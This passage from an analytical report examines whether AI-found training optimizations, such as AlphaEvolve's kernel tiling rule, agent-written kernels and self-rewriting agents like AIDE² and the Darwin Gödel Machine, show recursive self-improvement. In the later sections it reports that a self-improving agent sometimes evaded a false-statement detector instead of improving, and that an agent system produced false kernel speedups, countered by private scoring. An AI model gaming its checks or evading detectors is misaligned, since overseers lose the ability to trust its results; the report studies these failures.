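| 10¹⁹ | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.29 | 1.10 |

Change A would probably still save a lot of computation in a larger run. If B's multiplier kept falling at the same rate, B would save nothing at 10²¹ operations and would make larger runs less efficient. Karpathy's comparison covers only two sizes, too few to tell these patterns apart.

For a fair comparison, researchers should also tune the settings separately for each procedure at each size, since a badly tuned baseline makes any new method look better. They should count all the computation, not only the number of steps, and repeat the runs often enough to measure the noise. The strongest evidence would come from using the smaller runs to predict the multiplier for a much larger one, publishing the prediction, and then training the larger model.

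Such tests require a lot of computation. If the largest one used 1% of the computation of a 100-day production run, testing a single change would occupy all the company's training chips for a day. Agents could try thousands of changes on small models, but the company could test only a few of them at that scale.

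## How much a percentage saving adds to later progress

AlphaEvolve's tiling rule cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is still the best-documented saving in a full-size training run. A 1% saving shortens a 100-day run by one day. Ordinary progress in training efficiency produces the same percentage saving in roughly two to three days, though later gains that build on the saving could perhaps double its value.

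### From one kernel to the whole run

Suppose one operation accounts for 20 days of a 100-day run. Doubling its speed saves 10 days. Making it a million times as fast saves just under 20, because the other 80 days of work stay the same. In general, if a part takes a fraction p of the run and becomes s times as fast, its time falls from p to p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p:

new time = 1 − p + p/s

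saving = p × (1 − 1/s)

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967) that adding processors to a computer brings limited gains, because some of the work can't be divided among them. This limit is called Amdahl's law, and the same arithmetic applies to any process in which only one part gets faster.

For Gemini, the kernel's speedup s is 1.23 and the saving is 0.01. Since 1 − 1/1.23 is 0.187, the kernel's original share of training time, p, was 0.01 ÷ 0.187, or about 5.3%. Even a kernel that took no time would save only that much, and AlphaEvolve's new rule has already saved one percentage point of it. A kernel twice as fast as the original would save 2.7%, and one ten times as fast would save 4.8%.

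If "23%" instead means 23% less running time, p is 0.01 ÷ 0.23, or about 4.3%, and at most 3.3 points are left to save.

Rounding the saving to 1% matters more than this ambiguity. A true saving anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5% rounds to 1%, so p could be from 2.7% to 8%. Novikov and colleagues also report the 23% as an average, without saying whether they weighted it toward the matrix shapes that take up the most time. If some chips were waiting for data from others while the kernel ran, part of the speedup would not have shortened training, so the kernel could have taken up more than 5.3% of the time.

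### Compared with the normal pace of progress

If training efficiency grows threefold a year, it grows by about 0.3% a day, so a 1% saving equals about 3.3 days of progress. AlphaEvolve would have to find about 110 savings of this size every year to produce all of that growth.

A common estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the rate between about three- and fourfold. The best current estimate is higher, at tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. It comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

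| Yearly growth in training efficiency | Basis | Value of a 1% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 5.3 days |
| 3x | Common estimate | 3.3 days |
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.6 days |
| 50x | High end of Epoch AI's range | 0.9 days |

Estimates vary widely because companies rarely publish how much computation they used, and benchmarks become too easy before researchers can follow a trend for long. Comparing individual models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, the computation needed would fall 240-million-fold in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly, got rates from 2x to 400x a year with a median of about 10x, and calls the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's reviewer writes that his own guess might change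 from day to day.

The estimates also measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the nonprofit AI research institute MIRI, estimates the yearly fall in the computation needed to match an existing level of capability. Matching a level often takes less computation than reaching it first, because a developer can train a new model on the output of a stronger one.

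Some of the measured progress comes from using a few old inventions in ever larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the yearly gain may therefore come from larger runs. If so, researchers' new work adds less per day than the table suggests, and a 1% saving equals more days of that work.

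These estimates mostly count arithmetic operations, which a faster kernel doesn't reduce, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. The saving can also be compared with buying more chips. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a 1% saving equals about 2.3 days of that growth.

### Freed computation

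A saving can speed up later research by freeing computation for experiments, freeing engineers for other work, or helping to train a better model that finds more optimizations.

Researchers with 1% more computation may work less than 1% faster, because they still have to think of experiments and interpret the results. Economists describe such relationships by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Suppose research speed grows as the square root of computation, which is an elasticity of 0.5. The square root of 1.01 is about 1.005, so research goes about 0.5% faster. A search that would have found another 1% saving next year then finds about 1.005%, and the extra 0.005 percentage points are one two-hundredth of the original saving.

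The square root is only an illustration, but a plausible one. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research budget as efficiently as possible, the elasticity for each input equals that input's share of the spending. An elasticity of 0.5, which corresponds to the square root, would therefore fit a company that spends half its research budget on computation.

The extra gain is far larger if the freed computation speeds up all of a company's research and not just the search for kernels. Suppose this research makes training three times as efficient every year. Going 0.5% faster then adds about 0.55% to the year's progress, more than a hundred times the 0.005% from the kernel search alone. Later progress therefore depends much more on whether the company puts the spare computation into research that is moving quickly than on whether a faster kernel helps to find the next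 one.

However, Gemini's saving may free much less than 1% of Google's research computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computation for final training runs in 2024, and most of the rest for experiments. If Google's split is similar and only the final runs use the faster kernel, the saving gives experiments 0.11% more computation, and the 0.55% shrinks to about 0.06%. If the experiments use the kernel too, the full 1% applies. Novikov and colleagues report a saving in Gemini's "overall training time" without separating final runs from experiments.

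When AI agents do the research, a saving in inference helps more directly than a saving in training. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that inference efficiency determines how many automated researchers a fixed number of chips can run. Google could give the chip time it saves in training to such agents, but a 1% saving in training would not reduce the compute each agent needs.

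### Freed engineering time

AlphaEvolve also saved engineers months of work on the tiling rule. If it saves one engineer three months, that is about 0.1% of a 200-person team's yearly work, less than the saving in training time. But the team can repeat this with other kernels, even those where AlphaEvolve's version runs only as fast as the engineers' own. Forty such projects a year would free 5% of the team's time.

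Amdahl's law limits this route too. If kernel work takes up 10% of a research project and agents reduce it to nothing, the project goes only 11% faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI still expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time, and computation may become a tighter limit. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

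Extra researchers, whether people or agents, may also repeat one another's work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second factory doubles output, but a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Freed engineers therefore help most if the company has other useful problems for them to work on.

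### A better model

A company that could end training a day early can instead use that day to make the model slightly better. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A rough estimate based on their figures is that about 1% more training computation raises the index by 0.065 points, roughly a fifteenth of the one-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

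They estimate that research productivity has risen by about 9% per point since early 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent. At that rate, 0.065 points make research about 0.6% more productive. In their model, 1% more research effort eventually makes training about 1% more efficient, so the original 1% saving leads to a further gain of about 0.6%. If productivity rose by 15% per point instead, the further gain would be about as large as the original saving.

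The 9% is probably too high. The calculation is based on AI giving no productivity gain at the start of the period and a fourfold gain at the end. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. But they expect the gain per point to rise as models become useful for more kinds of research.

This route uses the same chip time as the experiments described above, so a company can't get the full benefit of both. The time saved for engineers is a separate gain.

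### The return per round

With a return per round of r, a first gain g leads to further gains of rg, r²g and so on. The total is:

T = g + rg + r²g + …

Multiplying the series by r gives the same series without its first term, so T − rT = g, and:

T = g/(1 − r)

This holds only when r is below one. Otherwise the total has no limit.

| Return per round | First gain | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
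| 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.11% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | No limit |
| 1.2 | 1% | 1.2% | 1.44% | No limit |

If training efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving is worth about 3.3 days of progress without feedback. Feedback raises that to about 3.7 days with a return of 0.1, and doubles it to about 6.7 days with a return of 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a return of about 0.6, and a total of 2.5%. But these figures are based on training efficiency and research effort both tripling each year. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, while research effort tripled, then each 1% of extra effort has produced about 2.1% more efficiency. This raises the return from 0.6 to about 1.2, which is above the threshold. Epoch AI notes that faster progress raises the return, but also that if much of the progress came from larger training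 runs, less of it should be credited to research, which lowers the return again.

Researchers still disagree about whether software progress alone could become explosive. It does in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether a shortage of computation would stop it. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

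The formula leaves out limits, delays and the rising difficulty of finding new gains. If each round sped up Gemini's kernel enough to cut another 1% of the original training time, almost none of the kernel's running time would be left to cut after five rounds. The same limit applies on a larger scale when AI can improve only part of the training process. Suppose AI can speed up half the work in a 100-day run, and each round doubles the speed of that half. The run falls to 75 days, then 62.5, then 56.25. The savings shrink from 25% to 17% to 10%, even though AI makes the same improvement to its half each round. The acceleration ends unless AI also learns to improve the other half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

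Further improvements get harder because researchers usually make the easiest ones first. One of Tadepalli's examples is removing duplicated text from training data, which helps a lot but only once. Burtsev allows for the rising difficulty by using a lower r.

The formula also gives the same total however long a round takes. If each round requires a new chip and takes four years, the third gain arrives eight years after the first. By then, training efficiency would have grown more than 6,000-fold at the pace of threefold a year.

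### Combining savings

Savings at different layers combine by multiplication, because each saving applies only to the time the others leave. Suppose a new training procedure needs half as many operations, better software cuts the time per operation by 20%, and a new chip then halves that time. The run takes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 of its original time, a saving of 80%, whereas adding the three savings would give an impossible 120%. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also multiplies the gains from better hardware, more investment and more efficient algorithms, and estimates that together they increase effective computation about tenfold a year.

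*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs about a decade of progress by multiplying the gains from separate improvements. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7, and several smaller improvements contributed a combined 2.6. The total is about 3,360, which leaves a factor of about 350 for the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. That switch contributed far more than all the other improvements, but only at large scale. In small training runs, the total gain could be a factor as low as 20.

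Time savings from two kernels in the same run add up, because the kernels take up separate parts of its time. If one takes 20% of the run and the other 10%, doubling the speed of both saves 10% and 5% of the original time, or 15% in all. The savings can be added only after using Amdahl's law to convert each speedup into a share of the run's original time.

Published speedups rarely come in that form:

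| Published figure | What it measures | Known effect on Gemini's training time |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | Speed of one matrix multiplication kernel | 1% less |
| 32% | Speed of an attention kernel for inference on GPUs | None |
| 0.7% | Computing resources recovered across Google's data centers | None |
| 2x | Throughput of a training pipeline at Klarna | None |
| 4.40x | Amazon's kernels compared with a benchmark's baseline | None |

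Google's 23%, 32% and 0.7% can't be added together because they are percentages of different quantities. Including the 1% would also count the tiling rule twice.

Even savings in the same run can interfere with one another. A new model design may no longer need an operation that engineers have made faster. Faster arithmetic may also leave chips waiting longer for data from other chips, so the run speeds up less than multiplying the separate speedups would predict. To measure the total saving, a company has to time training once with all the changes and once with none. For changes that affect only speed, a short test is enough, because each training step takes about the same time.

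## Whether these cases are a recursive loop or ordinary tooling

AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to shorten the training of later Gemini models, so its tiling rule is a clear case of research feedback. For the loop to be recursive, the shorter training would also have to make a later model better at finding such optimizations. No one has published evidence of that for the tiling rule or any of the other optimizations.

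Observers who accept the same facts interpret them differently. According to *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on a workshop that the Georgetown University research centre hosted in July 2025, some observers take the growing use of AI in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

### Four tests

Four questions help to separate these readings:

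1. Did developers use the AI's change to build a later AI model?
2. Would people or conventional software have needed much longer to find it?
3. Does the later model find more improvements because of it?
4. Does the cycle run without people choosing the targets and evaluators?

If engineers would have found the same change a month later, the AI deserves credit for only a month of savings. The process is recursive if the change helps the later model find more such changes. Gains could compound even while people chose the targets, so recursion requires autonomy only under a strict definition like Anthropic's.

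| Case | Used to build a later AI model | Hard to find without this AI | Helps the later model find more | Runs without people choosing targets and evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's tiling rule | Yes | Engineers might have needed weeks or months | Not measured | No |
| Borg rule | Indirectly at most | Unclear, though engineers had worked on the problem for years | Not measured | No |
| TPU circuits | Not reported | No for the 2025 circuit, unknown for the 2026 one | Not measured | No |
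| Generated kernels | Yes for a Meta ads model, not reported for language models | Usually no, but experts take much longer | Not measured | No |
| Rewritten training procedures | Not reported for full-size models | Mostly no, since agents combined known techniques | Not measured | No |

Only the tiling rule has clearly helped to train a model that can look for further optimizations. Agent-written kernels speed up the training of Meta's ads model, but that model can't write kernels.

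It is hard to judge what people would have found without AI. Only the 2025 TPU circuit has a direct comparison, because Google's synthesis tools found the same saving independently. For the tiling rule, the only guide is Google's estimate of the engineering time. If engineers would have matched the rule six months later, AlphaEvolve's contribution was 1% of six months of training, or a little under two days, and crediting it with 1% of every later run would greatly overstate it.

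People are also most likely to look for the largest savings themselves. On a run of 24 million chip-hours, a 1% saving is worth $240,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per chip-hour, which could justify three months of an engineer's time. A 0.02% saving is worth only $4,800, so no company would assign an engineer to it for long, but an automated search that costs $2,400 would still pay for itself. AI may therefore add the most where each saving is tiny, though it would take 50 savings of that size to equal the one from the tiling rule.

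### The case that the loop has begun

Google has presented the tiling rule as a loop since the 2025 white paper, in which Novikov and colleagues described it as a case of Gemini optimizing its own training. A Chinese technology writer with the pen name 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 ("Capybara in Silicon Valley") takes a similar view in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?", 2026). The writer argues that the direction matters more than the 1%, because a model in production had for the first time helped to improve the system that trains it.

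The phrase "its own training" can mislead, because the Gemini 2.0 models that searched for the rule did not improve by finding it. Google used the result to train other models, and the loop closes only if one of those models then does better in AlphaEvolve. This may well have happened, since Google keeps moving the system to newer Gemini models, but the company has not reported how much the faster kernel contributed.

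Clark bases his case on models' abilities. He describes the GPU kernel that Claude Fable wrote for KernelBench-Mega under the heading "The start of an RSI loop" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). He argues that writing kernels is one of the basic tasks of AI research, so a model that gets better at it is getting better at building AI. His argument is more cautious than his heading, since he says only that such skills could lead to recursive self-improvement.

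Clark is right that skill at writing kernels matters, because a loop made of kernel improvements can't get stronger unless models get better at writing them. But his example is a kernel for generating text on one workstation GPU, and he doesn't report that anyone used it to build another model. It is evidence of what AI could contribute to a loop, which would still require this kernel, or others like it, to improve a successor model.

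Anthropic's broader argument starts from the claim that most progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude already does much of this work. Even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, each researcher can direct far more work than before, and Anthropic expects this alone to produce compounding acceleration.

More work per researcher does not necessarily compound, however. If AI made every researcher four times as productive and stayed at that level, research would move at a faster but steady pace. Progress would compound only if the faster research produced models that raised productivity further. Anthropic has some evidence that the productivity gain is rising from model to model, though much of that evidence comes from staff estimates and counts of code, which the company warns are imperfect. It also accepts that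 the trend could stall if chips or energy run short, or if more training doesn't produce good research judgment, but it considers this unlikely.

### Kavukcuoglu's claims about Gemini

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, has made the strongest public claim. In a Financial Times interview published on November 29, he credited recursive self-improvement with Gemini's recent gains in ability and faster releases, according to Radar Digital. Google had just released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon), all between October 13 and November 18 according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Techkoll's *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu believes the new models have put the lab back among the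 leaders.

He had sounded more cautious ten days earlier on Google DeepMind's own podcast, hosted by Hannah Fry. He said that AI agents controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models. Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, reports that the agents plan and run experiments and evaluate the results. But Kavukcuoglu said that a full cycle, in which AI develops one generation after another without people, was still far off. He described each Gemini generation as hand-built, with no fixed recipe.

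The two interviews are consistent if he used the term broadly. The News International explains recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. Under that definition, an agent that finds a bug in Gemini's training code is part of the process, even if the fix doesn't help the next model find bugs. Google has plenty of this research feedback. The full cycle that Kavukcuoglu calls far off is much closer to what Anthropic means by the term.

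The size of the effect is unknown. Google has not disclosed how much computing power the agents control or how much of Gemini's improvement came from automated research. Publishing the agents' share of the computing power would help, but it wouldn't be enough to determine the size of the effect.

Suppose agents used 20% of the computing power and found 30% of the improvements, while researchers used the other 80% and found 70%. At the same rate, researchers with all the computing power would have found 87.5% as many improvements as the two groups found together. The agents would have raised the total by about 14%, less than half their 30% share. This assumes that the researchers had enough time and ideas to use the extra computing power well. If they didn't, the agents contributed more.

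Other causes could also explain the faster releases. Google planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and four models from one family may share much of their development. The company also has a financial interest in recursive self-improvement. Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* that the lab's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called it a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the AI industry's spending. Kavukcuoglu knows far more about Gemini's development than any outsider, so his claim is some evidence, but without figures it can't show whether the gains compound.

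### The case for ordinary tooling

Software has helped build its own successors for decades. Programmers compile new compilers with old ones. Engineers design processors with software that runs on earlier processors, and the new chips run that software faster. This cycle has helped computing improve greatly, but people supplied most of the new ideas in each round. In 2008, Yudkowsky gave the example of a compiler that speeds itself up but gains no new optimizations from the extra speed.

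A language model can suggest changes that no one has listed, and a better model usually suggests better ones. A saving in training could therefore improve the model that looks for the next saving. Compilers don't improve this way, because a faster chip only lets a compiler apply the same rules sooner.

That rebuts the claim that recursion is impossible here, but it doesn't show that recursion has happened. It also doesn't apply to every case. AlphaChip contains no language model, so a better Gemini doesn't improve its layouts. The Borg rule is a short formula that stays the same however much computing power it frees.

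Another objection is that each optimization works only once. A company that finds ten 1% savings every year will keep making training about 10% faster each year, which is valuable but not recursive. With recursion, the same search budget would yield more or larger savings over time, partly because of earlier savings. New chips and model designs may let the company keep finding ten savings a year, but they don't increase that number.

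People also still choose what to optimize. Yang, quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), makes this point and adds that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. If an AI can't tell whether its results are good, the process may stop after one round. Yang calls today's tools real progress for individual developers, but not genuine recursive self-improvement.

Judging results is also difficult in R-Zero, a system described by 卡皮巴拉在硅谷. One copy of a model writes problems and another learns to solve them. The writer earns the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time, which keeps the problems moderately difficult. The method raised a small model's average score on mathematics tests by 6.49 points. After several rounds, however, the answers it used as training labels got worse, and performance fell.

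Yang's objection is weaker where an evaluator can check the result exactly, as in the tiling search. Ordinary production code is harder to evaluate. Der Spiegel reports that Anthropic's developers must check AI-written code line by line because it too often doesn't work.

Anthropic gives a more favourable account. It says that Claude's code is now about as good as its engineers', and that an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. That is impressive, because good engineers had missed those bugs. But the reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds, which supports Yang's view that AI can't yet be the only judge.

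### Whether earlier savings help to find later ones

Newer models are better at optimizing training code. For example, the average speedup Claude achieved on Anthropic's small training program rose from about 3x to 52x in less than a year. But each new model also had other advantages, such as more computing power, better data and methods that people had developed. No published study has measured how much of the improvement came from savings that earlier AI systems found.

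The direct test is to train two models on the same budget, one with an AI-found saving and one without, and compare their results on an optimization task. This is impractical for a single small saving. On the rough estimate from Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a 1% saving makes later research only about 0.6% more productive. If results typically vary by 20% from one trial to the next, each model would need nearly 9,000 trials before a 0.6% difference was twice the random error.

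Testing all the AI-found savings together would be much easier. If they added up to 20% and the effect grew in proportion, the expected difference would be about 12%, and around 22 trials per model would be enough. The main expense would be training a second model without the savings. A company could try this first with small models, although the result might not hold for larger ones.

Running such a test on an agent's code takes less computation, because no one has to train a new language model. An agent consists of a language model and the surrounding software that gives it instructions, runs its tools and handles errors. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own surrounding software. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a hypothetical program that would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. The Darwin Gödel Machine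 uses benchmark tests instead of proofs, and it keeps even weak versions of itself because later versions built from them may perform well.

According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The score reached only 39% when the agent making the improvements stayed the same, so letting improved agents make the later improvements accounted for 11 of the 30 points.

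This is good evidence that one round's gains can help with the next, and none of the cases in the table has a comparison like it. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Rewriting an agent is a coding task, so a higher score on a coding test carries over almost directly to the next rewrite. A faster kernel affects the next search much less directly, through the training of a new model. The language model inside the agent also stayed the same, which probably limits how long such gains can continue. In another experiment, where the goal was to reduce false statements, the agent sometimes evaded the program that detected them rather than making fewer.

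*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) argues that a system is not self-improving if one agent does the task and a separate agent improves that agent, because the improved agent never uses its new skills to make further improvements. The paper's system therefore uses the same agent for both jobs and lets it edit its own code.

### AIDE², an agent that rewrote another agent

AIDE², from the start-up Weco AI, has two agents. The inner agent does research tasks, including machine-learning engineering and designing heuristic algorithms and GPU kernels. The outer agent only rewrites the inner agent's code. Weco announced the system on July 14, 2026, as the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026).

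The system ran for eight days without human intervention, and the outer agent went through 100 rounds of changes. It rejected about 90% of its proposals and kept seven successively better versions of the inner agent. On three benchmarks not used in the search, the final version outperformed one that Weco's engineers had tuned by hand over two years. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 cautions that these results come from Weco itself and that outsiders have not yet fully reproduced them.

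Weco took several precautions against misleading scores. Each version had the same computing budget, so the outer agent couldn't raise the score by making the inner one run longer. The tasks came from several fields, which made it harder to raise the score by specializing in one of them. The agents could see a public score, but the versions to keep were selected by a private score.

According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the initial version of AIDE² still produced many false speedups on GPU kernel tasks. The writer concludes that hidden tests and private scores prevent such cheating better than instructions in the prompt. A version that gains only by exploiting the public test is less likely to survive selection on a private score, unless both tests share the flaw it exploits.

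Weco has a scale of four levels for recursive self-improvement, and claims only Level 1 for AIDE²:

| Level | Requirement | Weco's position on AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI can run the improvement cycle, but people improve the agent faster | Exceeded |
| 1 | Automated improvement is more cost-effective than human development | Claimed |
| 2 | The improved agent is also better at making improvements | Tested but not claimed |
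| 3 | Progress keeps accelerating on the same budget | Not claimed |

Reaching Level 1 does not show that improvements compound, because an outer agent that never changed could reach it just by working more cheaply than Weco's engineers. Level 2 is much closer to recursion, and Weco tested it by putting an improved agent in the outer role. The new agent reached good results sooner than the original, but its best result was no better.

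Suppose the original outer agent needs 100 rounds to raise a score to 70, while the improved one needs only 60 but also stops at 70. Weco saves 40 rounds of computing, but the next cycle starts from an agent that is no better. The saving could still help Weco improve agents for other tasks, but it doesn't lead to growing gains on the same task. The outer agent changed only code, so the underlying language model may have set the limit. If so, a better language model would raise that limit, but much of the credit would belong to whoever built the model.

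The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, posted September 30, 2026) reaches a similar judgment about the field as a whole. It finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results fit this description. But Wu and colleagues conclude that "repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement", and that existing studies do not show reliably accelerating self-improvement.

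The survey compares the evidence on independent testing, control of the computing budget, transfer to new tasks, and results over several rounds. AIDE² does fairly well on the computing budget and new tasks, but has not yet been independently reproduced. Google measured a saving from the tiling rule in real training runs, but the published results cover only one round.

### What people still decide

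People chose the targets and evaluators in every case in the table, although agents often did the rest of the work. For example, Amazon's agents searched for kernels by themselves, but NVIDIA had chosen the 235 problems and written the tests. Recursive's system combined its own research ideas, but people had decided that it should lower the loss of a small language model in five minutes of training.

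The AI companies describe their own research in much the same way. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had not reached recursive self-improvement, and that Claude was still much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying them out. OpenAI published its position in September, and *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities, judge results, and decide whether to expand or stop a project. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the work its researchers hand to agents.

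OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal, set for March 2028, is an automated researcher that would also choose its own research questions. The company acknowledged that it does not yet know how to safely reach "aligned, full RSI", meaning full automation by AI systems that still follow human intentions.

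At Google, about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions, according to The News International's summary of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). This figure covers all kinds of code, so it doesn't measure how often people intervene in a kernel search. But it suggests that the agents working on Gemini are part of a process that depends heavily on engineers.

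The gap in judgment may be narrowing. Anthropic looked at 129 research sessions in which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models only the work before that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the AI's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

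Anthropic chose moments where the researcher could have done better, so a score above 50% does not mean that the model has better judgment than researchers in general. The judge was also a Claude model and may have favoured answers like its own. Because all the models were tested on the same moments, the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either score alone. The test covered only the next step within a project, not whether Claude could choose a worthwhile project or write a good evaluator for it.

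Companies may also keep people involved after AI can do the work without them. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Google does not intend to abandon human supervision completely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the main challenge in automating AI research is to keep people part of the process. A company that always kept people involved would never pass the test of autonomy, even if each of its models found more savings because of the previous model's work.
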